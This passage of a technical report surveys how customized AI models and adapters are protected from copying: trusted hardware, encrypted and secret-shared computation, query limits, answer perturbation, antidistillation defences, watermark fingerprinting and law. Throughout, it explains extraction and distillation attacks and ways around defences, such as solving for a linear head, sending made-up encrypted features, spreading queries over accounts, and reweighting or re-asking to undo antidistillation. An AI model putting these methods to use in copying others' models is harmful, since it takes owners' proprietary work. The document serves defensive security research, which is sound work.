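The customer and the owner must both trust Intel's hardware and the software they approved. Li and colleagues exclude side channels and copying through legitimate answers from their threat model. Their exception for a platform with out-of-date components, mentioned earlier, matters as much to the customer as to the owner, because a successful attack on the trust domain would reveal both secrets.

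### Computing on encrypted features

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the user doesn't have to trust the server's hardware. Take the earlier review classifier, whose secret head computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. If Enc(x) stands for an encrypted x, the user sends Enc(x₁) and Enc(x₂), and the server calculates

2 · Enc(x₁) − Enc(x₂) + 0.5 = Enc(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

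For features (2, 1), the user decrypts the result and gets 3.5. The server has seen neither the features nor the 3.5, and the user hasn't directly seen the weights 2 and −1.

Doing this for a whole network is very slow. Wei and colleagues list earlier systems that took between 145 and 644 seconds to classify one small picture. In their system, Gecko, the user runs a public encoder without encryption, then encrypts the features and sends them to the server. The server applies only its private head. A query took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds without a GPU in most tests and required at most 10.8 MB of communication. For the pneumonia example, a query took 0.43 seconds and the classifier was 87.7% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary head on the same encoder.

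An ordinary head uses only the encoder's final features. Wei and colleagues worry that this helps a thief, because the encoder has already discarded most of the irrelevant detail and left a simpler mapping to learn. Gecko therefore collects features from points throughout the encoder, 52 of them in ResNet50v2. A fixed public formula compresses the features from each point to 2,000 numbers, for 104,000 in total. The private head learns how much weight to give each group of 2,000.

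To find out whether the public encoder helps a thief, Wei and colleagues tried to copy a classifier of 101 kinds of object. The thief sent 6,400 ordinary pictures and trained on the probabilities that came back:

| Model under attack | Its accuracy | What the thief trained | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.5% | Whole network | 93.1% |
| Gecko | 95.5% | Whole network | 85.7% |
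| Gecko | 95.5% | A head on the same backbone, frozen | 83.4% |
| Gecko | 95.5% | A head on Gecko's exact encoder, frozen | 55.8% |

Reusing the exact encoder made the copy much worse, so Wei and colleagues conclude that exposing it gave these attackers no significant advantage, though they acknowledge that 85.7% is a substantial risk. In a separate test with 200 to 5,000 queries, a model that used only final features was easier to copy than Gecko, by 19 to 27 percentage points.

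### Solving for Gecko's head

All these attackers trained a copy. None tried the linear-equation attack, which works on a linear head with a frozen public encoder, the design of Gecko's main version. The server returns each logit minus the average of all the logits, which gives an attacker the same equations as the probabilities do.

With 104,000 features, each class has 104,001 unknowns, so the attacker needs about that many queries. The attacker with the exact encoder had only 6,400, and a huge number of different heads would have fitted the answers. In principle, 104,001 queries would be enough for a perfect copy, even using the attack that did worst at 6,400.

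The pneumonia classifier has 88,000 features. At 0.43 seconds each, 88,001 queries would take about ten and a half hours and transfer 0.8 TB. They would cost $880 at one cent per query, the price assumed earlier for the ticket sorter. The equations take about 62 GB to store, so one large server could solve them.

In practice, the result might be less exact. The encryption scheme, CKKS, introduces small errors, and solving the equations could magnify them because the features of real pictures overlap so much. Extra queries would reduce this problem, and the attacker needs fewer queries if some features are combinations of others. Because Gecko has so many features, the attack requires many more queries than it would against an ordinary ResNet50v2 head, which has 2,048 features and would need only 2,049 queries.

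A dishonest user can avoid the problem of overlapping features by sending made-up ones. Sending all zeros reveals the head's biases, and replacing one zero with a 1 reveals the weights for that feature, in both cases relative to the average over the classes. The server can't detect the made-up features because they arrive encrypted. Wei and colleagues assume that users send only genuine features, so their security analysis doesn't cover this attack. Preventing it would require users to prove, without revealing the picture, that they ran the encoder correctly.

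### Splitting numbers into shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets the two parties do the calculation together without either seeing the other's numbers. It often relies on secret sharing. Suppose all numbers wrap around at 100 and the hospital's secret is 7. The hospital picks a random number, say 62, keeps it as its own share, and sends the company 45. The two shares add up to 107, which wraps around to 7, but neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. To add two secrets, each party adds its shares of them.

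Multiplication takes more work. A helper first picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives each party shares of a, b and their product c. To multiply the hospital's x by the company's y, the parties reveal only the differences x − a and y − b, and use

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

For example, let x = 7, y = 3, a = 5, b = 9 and c = 45, ignoring the wrap-around. The parties reveal the differences x − a = 2 and y − b = −6, and the formula gives 45 + 18 − 30 − 12 = 21. Neither party knows a or b, so neither can learn anything about x or y from the differences. Each party calculates only its own share of 21, which it can use in the next step.

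Every such multiplication requires an exchange of messages, and steps such as comparing two numbers require many exchanges. Running the public backbone openly and using shares only for the adapter would therefore help. But Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CryptPEFT* that an ordinary LoRA changes layers throughout the backbone. The user would have to see each adapter's output in readable form before running the next layer, and could work out D from it, just as the GPU's operator could in PKUS.

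The safe alternative is to run most of the backbone on shares too. For a vision transformer with LoRA, sorting pictures into 100 types of object this way took about 546 seconds per picture over a simulated internet connection. CryptPEFT took 2.26 seconds on the same task. Its adapters receive features from the backbone's later layers but never send anything back to it, so the user can run the whole backbone without waiting for them. Only the adapters and the final classifier run on shares.

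Owners can't simply convert an existing LoRA to this design. When Xia and colleagues stopped an ordinary LoRA from feeding its results back into the backbone, its accuracy on house numbers fell from 91.8% to 63.2%. Without that feedback, the backbone's attention layers can't combine the adapter's changes from different parts of the picture. Xia and colleagues gave their adapters a simplified form of attention that needs only addition and multiplication, which raised accuracy to 90.3%. They tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work.

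### Training on data the owner can't see

The hospital and the company may also want to train the adapter together on the hospital's records. Several protocols hide the records from the company during training but show the hospital some of the model's internal values or predictions. Their designers considered this acceptable because those values are not the adapter.

The attacks in *VeilTune* show that the values are enough to copy it. The data's owner creates a new adapter θ̂ of the same shape and trains it to minimise

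Σ ‖g(X; θ̂) − o‖²

where X is a batch of inputs, o is what the protocol revealed about them, and g(X; θ̂) is what the new adapter produces for the same inputs.

The attacker built the copy mentioned earlier, with 99.2% agreement on SST-2, using only the hidden representations that the SAP protocol revealed for one batch of 32 examples. SecP-Tuning reveals only logits, which helped the attacker less: agreement was 91.0% from the batch alone and 94.3% with 512 public sentences added. A model that the attacker trained without the protocol agreed on 88.1%.

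The amount of data the attacker gets helps explain the difference. The adapter has 131,072 parameters, from rank-4 updates to two matrices in each of eight layers. A batch contains about 32 × 17 tokens with 1,024 features each, so if SAP reveals every feature, the attacker gets about 557,000 numbers. The logits for 32 film reviews give the attacker only 64 numbers, and 512 more sentences raise the total to 1,088. That is far too few to determine the weights, but evidently enough to imitate most of the adapter's decisions.

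VeilTune, the protocol proposed in the same paper, avoids the leak by keeping everything that depends on the adapter in shares:

1. The data's owner runs the public layers below the adapter on their own computer.
2. They split the resulting features and the correct answers into shares, and the company does the same with its adapter.
3. Together, the two parties calculate the predictions, the errors and the changes to the adapter, all on shares.
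4. After the last training step, the data's owner sends their shares of the finished adapter to the company, which combines them with its own.

The data's owner never receives a readable number that depends on the adapter, so the owner has nothing to fit a copy to. The company receives only the finished adapter.

Rare rounding failures can badly disrupt this kind of training because they shift a number by about four billion. VeilTune checks whether any entry in the gradient is suspiciously large. It stores the result as a shared secret bit, 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and multiplies the update by that bit. A bad step then changes nothing, and neither party learns that it happened. VeilTune skipped about 10% of steps on SST-2 and half on Yelp. On RTE, the adapter was 65.7% accurate with skipping and 52.7% without it, which is close to guessing.

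The adapters were nearly as accurate as those from ordinary training, scoring 86.4% against 86.7% on SST-2 and 90.3% against 92.0% on Yelp. But training took a huge amount of time and data transfer for such small datasets. Training on 32 film reviews took 2.5 hours over a fast local network, and each party exchanged 3.9 TB of data. Over a slower connection, it took 27.7 hours. SecP-Tuning had needed 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB on different hardware.

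VeilTune also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that the helper who supplies the random numbers doesn't collude with either of them. It doesn't stop the company from searching the finished adapter for traces of the hospital's records.

### Choosing between hardware and cryptography

| System | Private part | Backbone tested | Time | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
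| TDX service | Ordinary LoRA | Qwen3 0.6B | About 1.4 s per answer of up to 64 tokens | Intel's hardware and the approved software |
| Gecko | Task head | Image and audio encoders | 0.4–2.2 s per classification | Encryption, and users who send genuine features |
| CryptPEFT | Specially designed adapter | Vision transformer | 1.6–2.8 s per picture over a simulated internet connection | Both parties following the protocol |
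| VeilTune | LoRA during training | RoBERTa-large | 2.5 h for 150 steps on SST-2 | Both parties following the protocol, and an independent helper |

A TEE is currently the only practical choice of the three approaches for a customized model that writes text. It works with an ordinary LoRA, and owners can move to a data-centre GPU with its own TEE if they need a larger model. The cryptographic systems are fast enough for classification when the private part is small and comes at the end of the network. A hospital that needs one reading per X-ray can wait two seconds, but a chatbot would have to repeat a much larger calculation for every token.

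### The answers still leak

*VeilTune* treats every readable value that depends on the adapter as the answer to a query. During training, the protocol can hide all such values from the data owner because only the company needs the result. A customer who uses the finished adapter has to receive an answer, so none of these systems prevents customers from copying the adapter through queries.

Protecting the inputs can make this kind of theft harder to notice. An owner who can read incoming queries may get suspicious when a customer sends random words or thousands of pictures unrelated to the service. Gecko's server receives only encrypted features, so it can count a customer's queries but not inspect them. In a trust domain, the customer and the owner could both approve a program that examines the queries and reports only suspicious accounts. The customer would have to accept that the owner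 learns a little about how they use the service.

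## What makes copying through queries harder?

An owner who runs the model on a server sees every query and can count queries by customer, log them and close accounts. On a phone or laptop, the user can disconnect from the internet and query the model for hours without the owner seeing the queries. RAND rates copying as relatively easy when there are no access controls or query limits, and an offline device has neither unless the TEE provides them.

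### Counting queries on a device

*MLCapsule* (2018) describes an early design for a trusted execution environment (TEE) that limits queries. The owner sends the model to an SGX enclave on the user's computer, together with a maximum number of queries. The enclave counts its answers and returns an error once the count passes the maximum.

The weak point is that the enclave stores its query count in an encrypted file on the user's disk. The user can't read or alter the file, but they can copy it. In a rollback attack, a user who has paid for 1,000 queries saves the file while the count is at zero, asks 1,000 questions, then puts the old file back and restarts the enclave, which starts counting from zero again.

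To limit queries, the device needs a record of use that the user can't reset. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes monotonic counters, components whose value can rise but never fall. One way to make one is to burn a tiny fuse on the chip for each step. Burning a fuse for every query would soon use them all up, so a practical design might burn one per 100 queries. An honest user who restarted the device partway through a batch would have to lose the remaining queries, because otherwise an attacker could restart on purpose to get the same batch again.

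*MammothDP* (2026) uses a similar method to protect a different budget, the limit on how much a model may reveal about its training data. The TEE saves the remaining budget with a fingerprint of all the inputs it has processed so far. It runs only if this fingerprint matches a separate record, so an attacker can't regain spent budget by restoring an old file.

These limits inconvenience honest users too. *MLCapsule*'s customers pay in advance for a fixed number of queries and can't get more while offline. In another version of the design, the enclave answers only after the owner signs a hash of the input. The owner can then count queries without reading them, but the customer needs an internet connection for each one. The enclave also slowed two image classifiers by factors of about 1.6 and 2.2.

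Small devices such as sensors may lack the computing power to monitor queries. *TinyML Security* (2024) suggests encrypting their output. These devices usually report to another computer, which an attacker would also have to break into. This doesn't help when the user needs to read the answer.

### Daily limits and several accounts

If an owner allows L queries per account per day, an attacker with k accounts needs

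N / (kL)

days to make N queries. At 200 queries a day, the 10,000 queries in the StolenLoRA experiments would take 50 days from one account, but only two days from 25 accounts. The active attack in *VeilTune* used answers to just 544 inputs, which one account could collect in three days.

A daily query limit slows copying, but the owner can't set it below what honest customers need. A company that sorts a million support tickets a year sends about 2,740 queries a day, and at that limit an attacker with one account could collect 10,000 answers in under four days. Limits work better when honest customers need few queries. If a clinic never needs more than 20 X-ray readings a day, an attacker with one account and the same limit would need 500 days to collect 10,000 answers.

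Attackers use many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that Chinese AI companies spread requests over cloud providers, resellers that hide customer details, and proxy services, and that their software automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. An owner can ask for proof of identity or a deposit, but this also puts off honest customers. A counter inside a device is harder to get around, because an attacker needs another device for each new counter.

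### Giving away less in each answer

Returning only labels defeats the equation-solving attack on a linear head, and VectorHijack-SR did no better than guessing against it. It does much less against an attacker who trains a copy. In the experiments described earlier, copies of text classifiers lost at most three points of accuracy, and the simple version of StolenLoRA lost about eight on birds. Customers also lose the probabilities, so a support team, for example, can't pick out the doubtful tickets for a person to check.

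Rounding the probabilities is a milder measure, but even coarse rounding barely protects the earlier review classifier, which has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. If the service rounds to the nearest 10%, its three answers become 60%, 90% and 40%, and the attacker calculates weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41. For features (2, 1), the copy gives 96.0% and the original gives 97.1%.

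An owner can also add random noise to the model's answers. If the noise is new each time, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the answers, which cuts the error to about a tenth after 100 repeats. The owner can prevent this by reusing the same noise whenever an input is repeated, but training a copy on many different inputs still averages out much of the noise.

*MLCapsule* includes a more systematic method, which mixes the model's probabilities P with the average class distribution T:

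P′ = (1 − w)P + wT

The weight w is larger when the model is more confident. The method is meant to hide whether a particular example was in the training data. At sufficient strength, it reduced the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.97 to almost 0.5, the level of random guessing. But it doesn't change the predicted class, so someone copying the model still gets the labels.

### Answering from two adapters

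Wang and colleagues tried a defence designed for LoRA models in their StolenLoRA experiments. The owner trains two adapters, A and B, on the same task by minimising

L(A) + L(B) − λ · KL(A‖B)

L is the ordinary task loss, KL measures how much the adapters' probabilities differ, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. The service picks one of the two adapters at random for each query. For example, both might recognise a robin, but adapter A might give "robin" 90% and adapter B only 55%. The attacker then has to train on inconsistent answers.

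With 10,000 queries on the bird task, the defence lowered the copies' accuracy as follows:

| Attack | Loss with the owner's backbone | Loss with a different backbone |
|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets | 50.12 points (70.90% to 20.78%) | 5.56 points (6.77% to 1.21%) |
| StolenLoRA, all pictures sent | 22.95 points | 15.63 points |
| StolenLoRA, selected pictures sent | 9.63 points | 14.34 points |

An attacker who had the owner's backbone and chose which pictures to send would still get a copy that was about 64% accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's resilience to how it chooses queries and adjusts labels. The attack also takes many labels from its own picture descriptions, which the owner can't influence.

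None of these attacks took the defence into account. An attacker who suspected it was in use could send each picture five times and average the answers, with a 94% chance that both adapters had contributed. The query budget would then cover fewer different pictures. The owner could respond by choosing the adapter with a secret function of the picture, so that repeats get the same answer, but the attacker might get around this by changing a few pixels. Honest customers would also notice that the same picture sometimes gets different scores.

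### Making text harder to learn from

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of altering a language model's answers before customers see them. The hidden model was Qwen3 14B, and the attacker trained a LoRA on Qwen2.5 7B with 10,000 answers. The table gives the strongest setting of each method, with the hidden model's own score after the change:

| Change to the answers | Copy, mathematics | Copy, programming | Hidden model, mathematics |
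|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that made much difference, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming was unaffected because finished code already contains the logic of the solution.

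The hidden model's drop to 12.6% is odd, since it had worked out each answer before the defence deleted the working. The program that extracted the final answers may have lost many of them. If so, the copy was trained on damaged data, and the defence protects the hidden model less, and lowers its score less, than the result suggests. The copy was also worse at mathematics than Qwen2.5 7B had been before training, so a sensible attacker would use the public model instead.

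Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, changes how the hidden model chooses its words. It uses a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for the attacker's, and favours words that would make the proxy learn the task less well. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested it on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems alongside a cheaper method of their own, product of experts:

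| Defence | Hidden model's accuracy | Copy, ordinary training | Copy, weighted training | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |

In weighted training, the attacker estimates how much each answer would improve the copy on other problems. An answer with estimated value v gets a weight proportional to exp(ηv), where a higher η makes the attacker more selective. With η = 1, an answer with a value of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a value of 0. Spoiled answers, such as one that keeps repeating the word "raiding", therefore have little influence. Weighted training took no extra queries, yet it cut antidistillation sampling's protection from 23 points to 5.

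Even simpler methods work. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the lost accuracy by deleting repeated passages, and they also asked again whenever an answer was wrong. At the three weakest of the defence's five settings, with twice as many queries as problems, the copy did almost as well as it would have without the defence. Asking again only when an answer is wrong requires an attacker who can recognise wrong answers. But honest customers also have to ask again when the defence spoils an answer, so a query limit that allows for this helps the attacker too.

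Starting every answer with the word "First" added about five more points. Some services let customers write the beginning of an answer, though Anthropic removed this option in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Product of experts has a particular drawback for adapters. It mixes the hidden model's probabilities with the proxy's. Apart from a constant, the result is

log p = (1 − γ) log p_hidden + γ log p_proxy

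The natural proxy for a customized model is its public backbone, since that is where the attacker will probably start. The formula then becomes

log p = log p_backbone + (1 − γ)(log p_hidden − log p_backbone)

The last bracketed term is the adapter's effect. At γ = 0.65, the setting in the table, only 35% of that effect remains, so paying customers would also lose much of the customization.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that corrupts the style and structure of the answers. Copies trained on these answers still did worse on GSM8K after an attacker paraphrased the text with DIPPER, a model that rewrites whole paragraphs. But a paraphraser is a weaker tool for this than a general language model.

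Withholding a model's reasoning seems to reduce copying in practice. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. These safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figures are Anthropic's own and measure the data taken, not the quality of the copies. Allouah and colleagues found that even summaries of commercial models' reasoning improved a copy. This defence doesn't apply to a ticket sorter that returns one word, because it has no reasoning to withhold.

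### Why detection is weak

Some detectors look for queries that ordinary customers wouldn't send. *MLCapsule* can run one called Prada inside the enclave. Prada adds a query to a list only if it differs enough from the earlier ones. The list grows steadily under ordinary use but stalls when an attacker sends many slight variations. Comparing each query with 3,000 earlier ones took 38 milliseconds for tiny pictures and 2.2 seconds for larger ones of traffic signs.

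An attacker can avoid such detectors by sending ordinary task inputs, which usually produce better copies, as the earlier experiments showed. Questions to a language model can look just as ordinary. In *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues start with general prompts and collect technical terms from the answers. Their program then asks what each term means, what types there are, what it does and what it belongs to, prioritizing the questions that are hardest for the copy. One question is "What is anaphylaxis in clinical medicine?", which any medical student might ask. A detector might recognize the four fixed patterns, but an attacker could easily use a language model to reword the questions.

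Even a good detector produces many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 customers are copying the model, and a detector catches 90% of them but flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag nine attackers and about 100 honest customers. The owner can't reasonably ban them all, but could require further checks or mark the answers those accounts receive.

### Proving that a model is a copy

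*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) describes a way to mark a model's text so that the mark carries over into copies trained on it. The method builds on an existing watermark. For each new token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A copy trained on the text picks up some of this preference.

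To test a suspected copy, the owner gives it n passages to continue and measures g, the share of next tokens that are green. An innocent model should score about 0.5. The probability that it would reach a higher g by chance is at most

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If g is 0.55, 100 passages prove nothing, because p is 61%. With 1,000 passages, p is 0.7%.

Xu and colleagues' improvement is to favour the green tokens that a copy is most likely to learn. If a proxy gives token t the probability q, and all green tokens together have the probability G, the method changes the token's logit in proportion to

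q(1 − G) for a green token, or −qG for a red one

Suppose the proxy gives "refund" 60%, "replacement" 30% and "voucher" 10%, and only "replacement" is red. G is 0.7, and the changes are +0.18 for "refund", −0.21 for "replacement" and +0.03 for "voucher". This watermark hardly affects the unlikely "voucher", whereas the older one would raise it as much as "refund".

In one comparison at equal answer quality on GSM8K, p was 0.01 with the new method and 0.09 with the old one. The owner doesn't need to know the copy's backbone or see its weights. But a strong mark damages the answers. In one test the hidden model solved only 52% of the problems, compared with 87% for the same model without a defence in Allouah and colleagues' experiments. The evidence also weakens if the attacker mixes marked and unmarked text. Marking only suspicious accounts would preserve quality for everyone else, but an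 attacker with many accounts would then probably collect such a mixture.

If a classifier returns only labels, its owner can't hide a watermark in the wording of its answers. *MLCapsule* cites earlier work in which the owner trains a model to give particular answers to a few secret inputs. These answers would identify stolen weights, but a copy trained through queries may not learn them, because the attacker may never send those inputs. The owner could instead give a wrong label to one in 200 of each customer's queries and check later whether a suspected copy repeats the errors. An attacker who sent 10,000 queries would receive about 50 wrong labels. Honest customers would get them too, and an attack that adjusts its labels during training, as StolenLoRA does, might correct some of them.

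### Contracts and trade secrets

Proof of copying is useful only if the owner can act on it. The simplest legal basis for action is a contract that forbids customers from training competing models on the output, as the contracts of the large image services do.

Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, identifies two gaps in US law. Prosecutors have difficulty pursuing people abroad under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and companies that rely on trade secret law have difficulty proving that a competitor's model got its abilities from their model's outputs. A fingerprint could help prove this. But trade secret law allows independent development, so it doesn't protect an owner from a competitor who fine-tunes the same backbone on their own data.

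US lawmakers are considering stronger rules. By July 2026, according to Huxiu, the House of Representatives had passed a bill against the theft of AI models that relies on export controls and sanctions. In November, Hansen (2026) was still calling for it to become law in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Another proposal would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance for companies (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Both respond to foreign developers copying leading American models. Export controls and sanctions would be little use to the owner of a ticket sorter against a competitor in the same city.
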